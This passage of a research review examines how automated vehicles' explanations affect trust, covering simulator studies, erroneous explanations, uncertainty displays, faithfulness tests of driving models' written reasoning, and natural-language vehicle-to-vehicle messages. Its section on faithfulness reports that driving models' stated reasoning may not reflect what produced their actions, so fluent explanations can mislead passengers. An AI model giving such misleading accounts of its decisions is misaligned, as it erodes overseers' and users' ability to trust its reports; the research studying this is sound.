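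Later papers often cite this experiment, but its evidence on driving is fairly weak. Only one of six driving measures, straying off the road, showed a significant effect. The reported test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.011, which rises to about 0.065 after a standard correction for testing six measures. Drivers who heard the reason for the car's action left the road less often than those who heard only "Car is braking", but hearing the reason made no difference compared with hearing no message.

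The mood scores are also puzzling. According to the paper, a higher score means a better mood, but the average is 15.57 for the combined message, which drivers liked least, and 11.75 for the version they liked most. The printed figures are probably totals for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" before the researchers reversed the scale.

If the combined message does help, it may be because the driver still has to steer. A robotaxi passenger would feel the anxiety without getting the benefit, so a message giving only the reason may suit passengers better. Even for drivers, the benefit is uncertain. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a simulator study of 64 people in a Level 3 car, in which an explanatory interface did not significantly shorten the time they needed to take control.

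### Understanding without trust

Explanations can help people understand a car better without making them trust it more. In *Why Not Explain?* (2021), Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues gave 101 people different types of explanation, based on questions that someone might ask about the car's behaviour. Explanations that gave causes helped participants understand and assess driving events, but did not directly improve their trust. In a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues, drivers who heard why the car had asked them to take over felt they understood the system better, but their trust did not rise significantly. Xu and colleagues found the reverse with external displays, which raised trust but not understanding.

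Understanding a car's reasons may not lead passengers to trust it, partly because they can disagree with those reasons. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), many passengers found explanations reassuring, even when the wording was vague and confused them at first. But one passenger, who may have understood the car well, wanted to take over because some decisions and explanations "did not align with what I would have done".

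### Before or after the car acts

In Koo and colleagues' study, drivers always heard the message before the car braked. In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested whether the timing matters. Their 32 participants sat in a simulated Level 4 car and never had to take over. Each took four rides of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per ride.

On one ride, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each action seven seconds before acting, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it gave the explanation within a second after acting, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On the remaining ride, the car explained what it was about to do and asked for approval, as in "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?" If the participant said no, the car did not do it.

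Participants rated their trust significantly higher when explanations came before the action than on any other ride. Explanations after the action did little to raise trust. When the researchers averaged the ratings for the two timings, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanations. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly among the four rides.

Du and colleagues suggest that an early explanation reduces uncertainty and gives people time to prepare, so the car's action does not startle them. But the late explanations also gave reasons, so the early ones may have worked mainly as warnings. A fairer test would include a message without a reason, such as "Slowing down", seven seconds before the car acts. The closest comparison is Koo and colleagues' "Car is braking", which apparently did not improve people's opinion of the car, but it came only about a second before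 the car braked.

Each ride also had its own events, so the rides differed in more than timing. For example, participants heard a late explanation after a truck stopped abruptly and an early one before the car slowed for an oversized vehicle. A more frightening event could lower trust whenever the explanation came, but the events were probably about equally frightening, since anxiety was similar on all four rides.

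The 20 participants in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) also preferred early explanations, and *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, recommends giving reasons before the car acts.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 100 metres in seven seconds, though. It could announce a detour that early, but not an emergency stop for a child who runs out between parked cars.

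### Asking the passenger first

Participants rated their trust in the car lower when it asked for approval than when it explained and then acted, although Du and colleagues had expected trust to be highest when people could veto the car's actions. But when participants ranked the four rides for trust at the end, they placed the approval ride about level with the early-explanation ride and above the other two.

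The researchers suggest that people's idea of trust may differ from the one in the questionnaire, which covered qualities such as competence and dependability. Someone might feel safer with a car that asks first and still think it is less capable. Participants did rate the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that gave early explanations.

That may have been due as much to the content of the car's questions as to the fact that it asked them. One of its three questions, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", revealed that the car had trouble with the lane markings, while the early explanations were about traffic and emergency vehicles and revealed no such weakness. A fair comparison would use the same events for the questions and the explanations.

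Asking for approval also gives the passenger a job that Level 4 automation is meant to remove. She would have to watch the road to decide well whether the car should slow down, and if she is reading she can only guess. A question about the route would be easier, because a wrong answer would usually only delay her.

### Reasons that passengers cannot see

In theory, an explanation should matter most when people can't see the reason for the car's behaviour. *Information vs situation* (2025) reports an online experiment that included such a case. Researchers at Uppsala University ran it in late 2023 and early 2024, asking 206 participants to look at still images and imagine being the driver of an automated car.

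In one story, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. In the other, another car cut in dangerously on a highway and the automated car made an emergency stop. Half of the participants saw a simple display with navigation and speed. The others saw a full list of the data the car was processing, along with the action it recommended.

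On the suburban street, the fuller display made a significant difference to trust only when the car slowed down. Trust fell among people with the simple display, then recovered once they could see the school, but it stayed steady among people with the fuller display. This is what we would expect if the fuller display works by reducing uncertainty. The effect was small, however. A randomly chosen person with the fuller display would report more trust when the car slowed down than one with the simple display about 61% of the time, counting ties as half.

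Participants also chose what they would do at each point. The researchers converted these choices into the level of automation people were comfortable with, from 0 for taking over the driving to 3 for checking their phone. On the highway, the fuller display raised trust after the other car cut in, but didn't significantly change the level of automation people were comfortable with. On the suburban street, it changed that level only when the car slowed. The driving situation affected comfort much more than the display did, with people far less comfortable on the highway.

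The car had a good reason to slow down near the school, so people who kept trusting it were right to do so. But the car never slowed for a bad reason in the experiment, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, so the results cannot show whether the same display would have lowered people's trust when the car was wrong.

### Explanations in risky moments

Explanations may reduce trust when people feel they are in danger. The Uppsala paper describes a 2020 study by Ha and colleagues that compared no explanation, a simple one and one that attributed the car's behaviour to a cause. Causal explanations produced the most trust and no explanation the least when perceived risk was low, but the order reversed when it was high. A detailed explanation might draw attention to the danger, or come when people are too busy to take it in.

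Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, found no such reversal. Their 270 online participants watched 15- to 25-second videos in which an automated car followed another vehicle, changed lanes or braked in an emergency. Explanations affected trust about equally in all three situations. But participants did not rate emergency braking as significantly riskier than following another car, so the videos probably never made anyone feel in danger. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Ha and colleagues' result.

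Another 2020 study that the Uppsala paper cites, by Mackay and colleagues, found that drivers in a simulator judged the car trustworthy regardless of how much it told them about surrounding vehicles and its own decisions.

### Reassurance and human-like voices

Jin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an explanation should be factual or emotional. Each participant saw three versions of one driving situation, with messages in voice and text. One version gave only the car's status or decision. The factual version also gave the reason in neutral language, and the emotional version added soothing, sympathetic words.

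Both explanations raised trust and lowered perceived risk compared with the version without a reason, which agrees with Koo and colleagues' finding that reasons improve people's opinion of a car. But the type of message accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust ratings and had no significant effect on whether people intended to use such a car.

The only advantage of emotional explanations over factual ones in the reported results is in mood, where they scored 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale, although according to the abstract they did best "across multiple dimensions". The reassuring wording did not clearly increase trust. This is some evidence that a message can't raise trust just by sounding competent and caring, though a short video gives people little time to come to trust a voice.

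A longer conversation may have more effect. Antrobus, Burnett and Large (2018), in *‘Trust me – I’m AutoCAB’*, gave 23 people two seven-minute rides in a simulated robotaxi. On one ride, an actor on a video link played a talking assistant called AutoCAB. On the other, a touchscreen offered the same help with news, music, email and problems on the journey. Given a choice for a third ride, 20 of the 23 picked AutoCAB.

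Average confidence was 5.5 with AutoCAB and 4.8 with the touchscreen, but the two scored about the same on other aspects of trust. Because the questionnaire covered several aspects, a single difference could be due to chance. One participant's comment suggests how a voice might raise confidence without adding information: "I felt as if something was taking care of everything for me." Another chose the touchscreen because they worried about what a voice system might record. This participant distrusted the company's use of data rather than the driving.

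Few of these experiments compare spoken, written and drawn explanations with the same content. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) brings together four experiments, published between 2021 and 2023, on feedback through light, sound, augmented reality, text and touch. In the first three, the feedback helped first-time passengers understand the car and feel safe and in control, but it was less useful in the fourth, where the car had non-critical failures. Schneider chose not to measure trust, so the four experiments do not show which type of feedback affects it most.

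Some evidence supports detailed drawn displays. In a 2019 virtual reality study by Morra and colleagues, cited in the Uppsala paper, a complete picture of the car's surroundings took more mental effort but made the ride less stressful. People who saw it were also more willing to try a real automated car.

### Pooled estimates

No meta-analysis appears to estimate the average effect of explanations on trust in automated vehicles. The closest is *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, which pools results on human-like features from 66 articles with 5,903 participants. On average, these features made almost no difference to trust (0.04 standard deviations), but human-like sound raised it by 0.30 standard deviations and human-like visual features lowered it by 0.48.

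Sounding human may explain only part of the figure for sound. People can listen to a voice while looking elsewhere, so they may also take in more of the message.

Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies of automation in general in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Trust may follow a different pattern, since the analysis was about task performance.

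The studies of explanations would be difficult to pool because their baselines differ. Du and colleagues compared explanations with silence, but Jin and colleagues' "no explanation" version still stated what the car was doing, which Koo and colleagues would have counted as a message.

### Assistants built on language models

Antrobus and colleagues needed an actor to play an assistant that could talk freely. Language models can now do this, but several recent experiments use them for something other than explaining the driving. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram and Yu (2025) tested an assistant with 40 people on a test track. It checked in with drivers to counter the fatigue of having little to do in a partly automated car.

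Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 drivers use a simulator with no assistant, with a scripted one and with one based on ChatGPT. This comparison tests what open-ended conversation adds to an assistant, not whether the assistant's explanations help. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied progress updates from an assistant working through a multi-step task. Such updates could make the assistant seem more trustworthy to a passenger, but they don't necessarily show how well the car drives.

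Feng's warning about plausible wording also applies here, because the software that chats with a passenger may not help drive the car. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (2026) deals with the abilities that a human-like assistant seems to have.

The questionnaire in *When2Talk* partly separates trust in the assistant from trust in the car. Participants first rate how much they trust automated vehicles. Later they rate whether they trusted the car's decisions to speak at once, wait or stay silent. Repeating the first question at the end would show whether good timing had also raised their trust in the driving.

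A fluent assistant can also give a false reason for braking. In *What did my car say?* (2025), errors in explanations lowered people's ratings of the car's driving even though the driving was identical.

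## Experiments with explanations that are wrong or reveal a fault

In 2025, Kaufman and colleagues tested what people think of a car that drives well but explains itself badly. For *What did my car say?*, they showed 232 people in the United States videos of a simulated automated car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian in the road or another driver running a red light. The videos lasted 10 to 30 seconds, and each participant watched nine scenes three times each, in random order. The car drove identically every time, but its explanation, which it spoke aloud and displayed on the dashboard, was different. These are the average ratings out of 10, with the share of answers in which people would rather rely on the car than take control:

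| Explanation | Example, when the car brakes for a pedestrian | Comfort relying on the car | Confidence in its driving | Would rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 4.59 | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.48 | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.71 | 2.84 | 16% |

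Confidence in the driving fell by 2.32 points, although only the words had changed. Explanations that described a wrong action that would have caused a crash lowered confidence by about half a point more than those that described a harmless one.

Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the action right before the reason, partly because some participants said a wrong action worried them more. The ratings don't clearly support this advice. The wrong reason alone accounted for 1.48 points of the 2.32-point drop. The wrong action was only tested together with a wrong reason, when ratings were already low, so the experiment can't show which error is worse.

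Participants also saw each scene three times, which made the errors easy to spot and may have revealed what the researchers were comparing. A passenger in a real car hears only one explanation, once, and may not be looking at the road.

### Whether it is fair to mark down the driving

The drop in confidence surprised the researchers, since participants had watched the car drive correctly. But the question asked about the car's "driving ability", which includes situations that the video didn't show. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may overestimate her speed and misjudge a closer encounter, and twenty seconds of good driving can't rule that out. The lower ratings would be wrong if participants were rating only the driving they saw.

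How much a wrong explanation should lower confidence in a car's driving depends on whether the explanation and the driving rely on the same view of the scene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one car in ten has faulty perception. Faulty cars give a wrong reason 50% of the time, and sound cars give one 5% of the time. Hearing a wrong reason then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 53%. If separate software writes the explanations and makes mistakes equally often in both kinds of car, hearing a wrong reason should leave the probability at 10%.

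Participants could not know which kind of car they were watching, so it was reasonable to rate it lower, though it is impossible to say whether 2.32 points was the right amount. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a car could have separate indicators for its explanations and its driving, to reassure passengers that it can still drive when an explanation is wrong. They add that separate indicators could mislead passengers if the two systems are connected.

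Participants' doubts seem to have stayed fairly specific. Their answers to questions about trust in autonomous vehicles hardly changed between the start and end of the experiment, except that they felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions.

Doubts about a car's explanations can also make drivers less responsive to its requests to take control. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car, which may need its driver to take over, with a talking assistant. The assistant's information was always accurate for some drivers and accurate 67% of the time for others. Drivers with the less accurate assistant took longer to take control when asked. They also complied with fewer of these requests when the assistant gave its reasons only on demand. Wariness is sensible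 after so many errors, but ignoring a genuine takeover request puts a driver in more danger than never hearing an explanation.

### Explanations that expose a car's mistakes

The car in Kaufman and colleagues' videos could have perceived everything correctly and still given the wrong explanations. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) examined how passengers react when explanations reveal that the car has misidentified something. The 39 participants each took three rides of about four to five minutes in a virtual reality simulator. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

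On one ride, the explanations were vague enough to hide any mistakes. The car called pedestrians "road users", called everything from bicycles to cars a "vehicle", and mentioned a "traffic sign" without saying that it was a red light. On the other two rides, it gave details. One of these had a single error in 22 explanations, when the car called another car a van. The other had 12 errors in 24, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist or announcing that a green traffic light was switched off. Passengers rated each ride on scales from 1 to 7:

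| Explanations | Anxiety | Feeling of safety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.81 | 4.89 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 error | 2.79 | 4.93 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 errors | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.87 |

The ride with 12 errors made people significantly more anxious than either of the others. Passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 4.9 times on the ride with 12 errors, 2.3 times on the vague ride and 1.6 times on the ride with one error. Their wish to take over was significantly stronger on the ride with 12 errors than on the vague ride, but not significantly stronger than on the ride with one error.

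Passengers in a study by Omeiza and colleagues felt as safe with detailed explanations that contained one small mistake as they did with vague ones, although the researchers had expected vague explanations to make people feel safest. Perhaps passengers forgave the mistake or never noticed it, since few people would care whether the vehicle in front was a car or a van.

The experiment did not include detailed explanations without errors, and each ride followed a different route. The researchers chose the 50% error rate as an unrealistic extreme, so the study gives little idea of how many errors passengers will tolerate. That number is probably between one and 12 in a short ride.

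### When the anxious passenger is better informed

Vague explanations, or silence about mistakes that don't affect the driving, can make passengers comfortable by withholding information, which is a poor basis for trust. One passenger said that with general words it felt "like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". But the car may have been misidentifying things on that ride too, and the general wording would have hidden it.

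The passengers who heard 12 mistakes were less comfortable but knew more about the car. Whether they were too anxious depends on how often a car that mistakes pedestrians for cyclists goes on to drive badly. The researchers had set up the simulator so that this never happened, but on real roads it presumably sometimes would. Omeiza and colleagues note that even small errors of this kind could matter in complicated traffic, because a bicycle and a motorcycle look alike but move differently.

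One passenger on the ride with many errors felt slightly anxious and inclined to take over, but said, "nevertheless, I felt safe in the vehicle." This may be close to the right response, because the passenger lowered their opinion of the car's perception but still gave it credit for stopping whenever it should.

One argument for still sparing passengers the details is that someone in the back of a robotaxi can't take over, so worrying does them little good during the ride. Omeiza and colleagues point out that remote operators and developers have more use for a record of every mistake. But passengers can also report a car that keeps misreading traffic lights or decide not to ride again, and vague explanations would take away their reason to do either. When worry is measured with an anxiety score, all of it is counted as harmful, so the score can't be used to choose between honest explanations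 and soothing ones.

### Telling drivers about faults in advance

Drivers can also learn about a car's weaknesses before they set out. In simulator research from 2019, trust did not dip after a malfunction among drivers who had been warned. The research consisted of two studies at Ulm University, both with a Level 3 car on a motorway.

In the first study, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 before the drive and after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. In the group that had no malfunction, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. For the other group, the car signalled a fault halfway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, was back at 5.74 by the next rating, and ended no lower than the first group's.

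The car also twice asked drivers to take over because it had reached the limits of what it could handle. Trust dipped slightly after the first request and recovered, but it fell after the second and had not recovered by the last rating, which suggests that repeated requests might wear trust down. However, the researchers used a longer questionnaire for the last rating, and for the one just after the malfunction, than for most of the others, so some of the change in scores may come from the extra questions. Trust dipped by 0.11 at the halfway point even among drivers who had no malfunction.

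The second study had 47 participants and no takeover requests. Before the drive, about half learned that glare and reflections, for example from the white side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The rest heard only that the car had a safe mode. When the car malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the uninformed drivers and from 5.75 to 5.67 among the informed ones.

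The advance information did not significantly lower trust at the start either (5.19, compared with 5.33 without it), so honesty about faults seems to have done little harm. But only 11 uninformed and 12 informed drivers experienced the malfunction. The researchers analysed each group's dip in trust separately, and a significant dip in only one group does not establish that the groups differed. It is also unclear whether any difference came from the explanation or the practice stop.

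Steady trust was a sensible response for the informed drivers, because the car did what they expected and stopped safely. The quick recovery among the others is harder to judge. They had seen the car fail once in a short drive, and soon trusted it as much as drivers who had never seen it fail. Perhaps the safe stop impressed them. In both studies the car detected its own fault and dealt with it, and that kind of malfunction least justifies a lasting loss of trust. A car that drifted out of its lane without warning would be a harder test of whether trust recovers.

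### Showing how sure the car is

A car can also display the automation's uncertainty during a drive, for example with a bar that shrinks when snow covers the lane markings. In a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw bars showing this uncertainty took control sooner but trusted the automation less, according to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026). The same paper cites another study in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised both trust and awareness of the situation.

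These results don't necessarily conflict, because seeing the car's uncertainty can reasonably lower trust that was too high and raise trust that was too low. Lower trust combined with a faster response is good for someone who may have to take over.

A display of uncertainty can draw the driver's attention away from the road. Omeiza and colleagues describe two 2019 studies by Kunze and colleagues that tried to reduce this problem. In one, an animated heartbeat showed how uncertain the car was, which made people more aware of the situation and helped them calibrate their trust. In the other, a display at the edge of the driver's vision conveyed the uncertainty without making drivers look down at the instruments. This reduced their workload and improved how they took over from the car.

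An abstract bar may also hide the source of the car's uncertainty, so a driver who sees the bar shrink doesn't know whether to look for a missing lane marking or a half-hidden child. But more detail doesn't always help. The 2026 paper also cites a study in which showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

Researchers have started to test the idea on pedestrians too. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 people in virtual reality met a car that was uncertain whether to yield at a crossing without traffic lights. The study treats both the car's movement and its external display as ways to signal uncertainty. In principle, this could help pedestrians with a light that is right on 95 approaches out of 100, by marking the five they should worry about.

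It would only work if the car calculated a higher uncertainty for those five. If the car wrongly classified a pedestrian as a cyclist with high confidence, it would show no uncertainty, and drivers used to watching for the bar might stop looking for other signs of trouble.

### Explanations that do not reflect the cause

An explanation can describe the road and the car's action correctly and still give the wrong reason for the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision.

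Many recent driving models write their own explanations. These models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, the car's recent motion and some text. They then write their reasoning, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and produce a path for the car to follow. The path can depend on the written reasoning, but also directly on the inputs. Developers usually compare the text with a reference answer and the path with a recorded drive, so a model can score well on both even if its path does not depend on its text.

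For example, a model might have learned to slow down at every crossing and, separately, to mention any pedestrian it sees. At a crossing with a pedestrian, it slows down and writes that it is slowing for her. A passenger would not notice that this explanation is wrong until someone stepped into the road where there was no crossing and the car did not slow down.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, looked for such gaps in four driving models. They edited a model's reasoning, for instance by replacing the sentence about yielding with one claiming that the path was clear, and let the model produce a new path from the same images. Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and subtracted its effect:

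effect of meaning = change in path after the altered text − change in path after the paraphrase

Reversing the meaning changed the path much less than blanking the cameras did. The researchers also erased objects from the images that a model's text had given as the reason for its driving, and checked whether the text and path changed. They conclude from the two tests that the models' reasoning is only weakly connected to their driving.

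Blanking the cameras removes all of the car's visual input, so almost any edit to a sentence would seem to have a small effect by comparison. The result is also partly reassuring, because a car that still stops for a pedestrian after someone has changed its text to "the path is clear" is safer than one that acts on the text. But in that case the written reasoning did not make the car stop, so passengers should not treat it as the reason.

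Manalu and colleagues describe earlier work by Song and colleagues that points to the same conclusion. Song and colleagues trained models with and without written reasoning and found that models could still plan well without it. They suggested that the reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than its cause.

A fluent explanation is also poor evidence that a model understands what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car going through a green light while a pedestrian waits by the crosswalk and a van is parked at the side. The car is moving because of the light, the pedestrian would matter if she stepped out, and the van doesn't matter. The researchers tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on 7,285 questions about such differences. The best model got 70.6% right, and four did worse than chance, which is about 46% for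 this mix of two-option and four-option questions.

They also asked the models to plan a path for an altered scene, such as one where the light was red. Models that answered the questions well were no better at planning these paths, though with so few models, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. But many of the models overreacted to the imagined change or kept to their original path, so a model that answered a question about a red light well might still not plan to stop for one.

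It may be possible to train models to give reasoning that is more faithful to their decisions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) had people evaluate an advanced driving model and found that better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. They report that their own training method improved faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two existing methods without making the driving worse. They also warn that reasoning can help a model drive better without being a true account of its decisions.

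Some cars could instead use separate software to explain the driving afterwards, like the explainer in Omeiza and colleagues' simulator. It predicted the car's action from the objects around the car. If the prediction was right, it reported the objects that had most influenced its own prediction. If the prediction was wrong, it used fixed rules and the simulator's record of the scene to produce a suitable reason. Passengers therefore heard an explanation that fitted the action even when the explainer had failed to predict it.

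Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object to explaining one model with another. They argue that the second model can't be completely faithful to the first unless the two are identical, which would make the second unnecessary. An approximate explanation can still help an engineer find a fault. The objection is stronger when the explanation is meant to win a passenger's trust, because the passenger can't tell how approximate it is.

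The earlier argument about fairness also changes when a car's explanations are only weakly linked to its driving. People then have less reason to rate the driving lower when an explanation is wrong, and equally little reason to be reassured when it is right.

### Whether any explanation will do

Some evidence suggests that people take explanations as a sign of competence and trust a system more for giving them, whatever their content. Omeiza and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations, which carry no real information, had positive effects similar to those of genuine ones. Kaufman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe the system even when its explanations were wrong.

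Kaufman and colleagues' own results rule out the strongest version of this idea, that only the presence of an explanation matters, because wrong explanations lowered every rating compared with accurate ones. Their videos did not include a car that gave no explanation, so a wrong explanation might still have been better than none, though it seems unlikely that "Merging right" would reassure anyone in a car that is braking.

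The results of these studies probably differ because people could check what they heard more easily in some than in others. Kaufman and colleagues point out that most adults can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, while few can check the reasoning behind a medical diagnosis. The simulator rides also fit this explanation. Passengers objected to frequent, obvious mistakes, but were as comfortable with vague statements they couldn't fault as with detailed ones that were nearly all correct.

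This is less reassuring when a language model writes the explanations. A passenger can see a pedestrian and feel the car brake, but can't tell whether the car braked because of the pedestrian. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that a planner can choose a safe path while giving a misleading explanation. Everything the passenger could check on such a ride would be correct, so their trust would probably rise.

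Feng suggests that a good conversation with a car's assistant after a driving failure might restore people's acceptance of the car before its driving has improved. Feng would therefore judge attempts to repair trust by what people later let the car do, as well as by how they feel at the time.

To test whether an explanation is faithful, someone with access to the model has to change its reasoning or its camera images, as Manalu and colleagues did, and see whether the car drives differently. Even better-designed passenger ratings will not reveal this, because passengers would give the same rating to a true reason and a plausible substitute.

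## Messages between vehicles, and whether people can follow and trust them

People usually can't read V2V messages, so some researchers want vehicles to write them in ordinary language. People could then check the messages, and human drivers could take part in the exchange.

### What vehicles send each other

The main US standard for these messages is SAE J2735. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists its message types. Vehicles regularly broadcast a basic safety message, which includes their position and speed. Other messages cover traffic lights, road layout, weather and hazards. European vehicles use separate messages for position and movement (CAM) and for hazards (DENM).

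Most of these messages consist of numbers and flags. A traffic-light message, for instance, gives the current signals and the time left as lists of whole numbers. A passenger couldn't read it, but software can easily translate hazard codes, because each one has a fixed meaning. Some cars on sale in Europe already translate these codes into dashboard warnings for the driver.

Many research systems send learned features, which are numbers from inside a neural network that summarise what a car's sensors have picked up. They need far less radio capacity than raw camera images and keep more detail than a list of detected objects. But even the engineers who built the network can't look up what a particular number means, so nobody can reliably translate the message for a passenger.

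Other cars may misinterpret learned features too. Gao and colleagues point out that two networks with the same design can represent the same street differently if their training data differed slightly. Combining their features can then give wrong results without any error message.

### The case for ordinary language

Gao and colleagues argue that a short sentence can include what a car has seen, what it will do and why. In one of their examples, a car reports that it is slowing down because a cyclist on the right looks unsteady. The message is under 100 bytes, and any car with a language model could use it, regardless of manufacturer.

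People could use it too. A human driver can't make sense of another car's predicted path as a list of coordinates and has no way to broadcast one. But the driver could hear "work zone ahead" through the dashboard or a phone. In principle, the driver could also tell nearby cars about a fragile load that prevents hard braking.

The same paper responds to several objections. Words such as "nearby" are vaguer than coordinates, but Gao and colleagues reply that messages can include distances, and they accept that vehicles may sometimes need to send exact numbers as well. They answer the objection that language models are slow by saying that the models are getting faster. Anyone who can speak could try to give a car orders, but they say a car could obey a police officer and not a five-year-old.

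Their argument for ordinary language is weakest against coded messages. A dashboard can already turn a hazard code into a sentence, and the translation is fixed, so it can't contain an invented reason. Ordinary language has a clear advantage for things that have no code, such as an unsteady cyclist. For common hazards, a code with a fixed translation may work just as well.

### Learning which messages help

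*CoopReflect* tested messages in ordinary language in a driving simulator, with language models controlling the vehicles. Every half second of simulated time, each model received a written description of what was visible from its vehicle and recent messages from other vehicles. It reasoned in writing, then chose a command such as "go" or "slow down" and wrote a message.

In three of the six scenarios, one vehicle could see a danger that another could not. For example, a car had to turn left past a line of trucks that hid the oncoming traffic. The truck at the front could see that traffic and send messages about it. In the other three scenarios, the vehicles' plans conflicted, as when a car needed to join a highway and another was in its way.

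After a crash or a standstill due to poor cooperation, the models held a joint debriefing. Each reviewed a few moments from the attempt, mostly from just before the failure. One model proposed a plan for everyone, and the others commented on it and revised it. Each model then wrote notes for itself, which the researchers added to its instructions for the next attempt. The models did not change, so everything they had learned was in text that a person could read.

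These are the collision rates in versions of the scenarios that made a crash likely. The models in the third column of figures learned individually from their own mistakes, and the figure is the better result from two ways of doing this:

| Scenario | Untrained, no messages | Untrained, with messages | Trained individually, no messages | Joint debriefing, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a truck, oncoming car hidden | 93.3% | 91.1% | 62.0% | 1.1% |
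| Another car runs a red light | 93.3% | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Left turn, view blocked | 93.3% | 85.6% | 64.4% | 6.7% |
| Overtaking, agreeing with an oncoming car | 89.9% | 87.8% | 32.8% | 3.3% |
| Joining a highway | 100.0% | 67.2% | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| Leaving a highway | 33.3% | 53.3% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

In the left turn, the collision rate fell from 85.6% for untrained models with messages to 6.7% after joint debriefing. The debriefed models completed 92.2% of the turns, so they did not avoid collisions by refusing to move.

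Both the training and the messages seem to have helped. Without messages, trained models still crashed in most of the left turns, presumably because a truck blocked the car's view. But when joining a highway, training without messages cut the collision rate from 100% to 15.0%, so messages can have added little there. The researchers did not test joint debriefing without messages, which would have separated the two effects more clearly.

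Messages sometimes made the models perform worse. When leaving a highway, both untrained models and models that had learned individually collided more often when they exchanged messages. When joining one, the individually trained models also did slightly better without messages, but the untrained models did much worse without them. The researchers suspect that badly chosen messages acted as noise.

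Joint debriefing did not always solve this. When the researchers placed the vehicles at random, the debriefed models collided in 24.4% of attempts to join the highway, compared with 8.9% for the best models without messages. All the highway results are uncertain because each method had only three training runs and results varied widely between runs.

The models also had trouble with long messages from other models. In one run, a broken-down truck and the car waiting to overtake it ended up using "hold" when the gap in the oncoming traffic was too small and "go" when it was safe. The car was still supposed to check the gap with its own sensors. A person who overhears "go" may not know whom it is for, which is also a drawback of displaying "walk" on a car's bumper.

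### Messages with a fixed structure

In *LangCoop*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of simulated cars drive ten routes. Each car's message combined numbers, such as its position and speed, with written descriptions of the scene, nearby objects, its goal and its intentions. The driving score, out of 100, rewards a car for completing its route and penalises it for collisions and other infractions:

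| What the cars sent | Average message size | First car's score | Second car's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 KB | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Camera image | 43.1 KB | 15.3 | 31.3 |
| Written message with numbers | 1.8 KB | 35.1 | 42.8 |
| Both | 44.9 KB | 33.1 | 48.8 |

Messages helped the untrained models in *LangCoop*, but messages alone did little for untrained models in several of the *CoopReflect* scenarios. One reason may be that *LangCoop* specified in advance what every message should contain. Even so, the cars still drove badly, with scores below 50.

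Neither experiment establishes that words work better than codes. Some of LangCoop's improvement might come from the positions and speeds, which the researchers did not test separately. *CoopReflect* reports that Coopernaut, an earlier system that sends learned features, had a collision rate of 18.1% in the left turn. But Coopernaut had to interpret laser scans, while the language models received accurate written descriptions of their surroundings, so the comparison favours the language models.

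### Whether people could follow these messages

*CoopReflect* describes its models' conversations as "human-interpretable", and *LangCoop* argues that language makes cars' decisions more transparent. Neither paper measured whether people understood or trusted the messages. The researchers could read them easily, but unlike a driver at a junction, they had designed the scenarios and could take as long as they liked.

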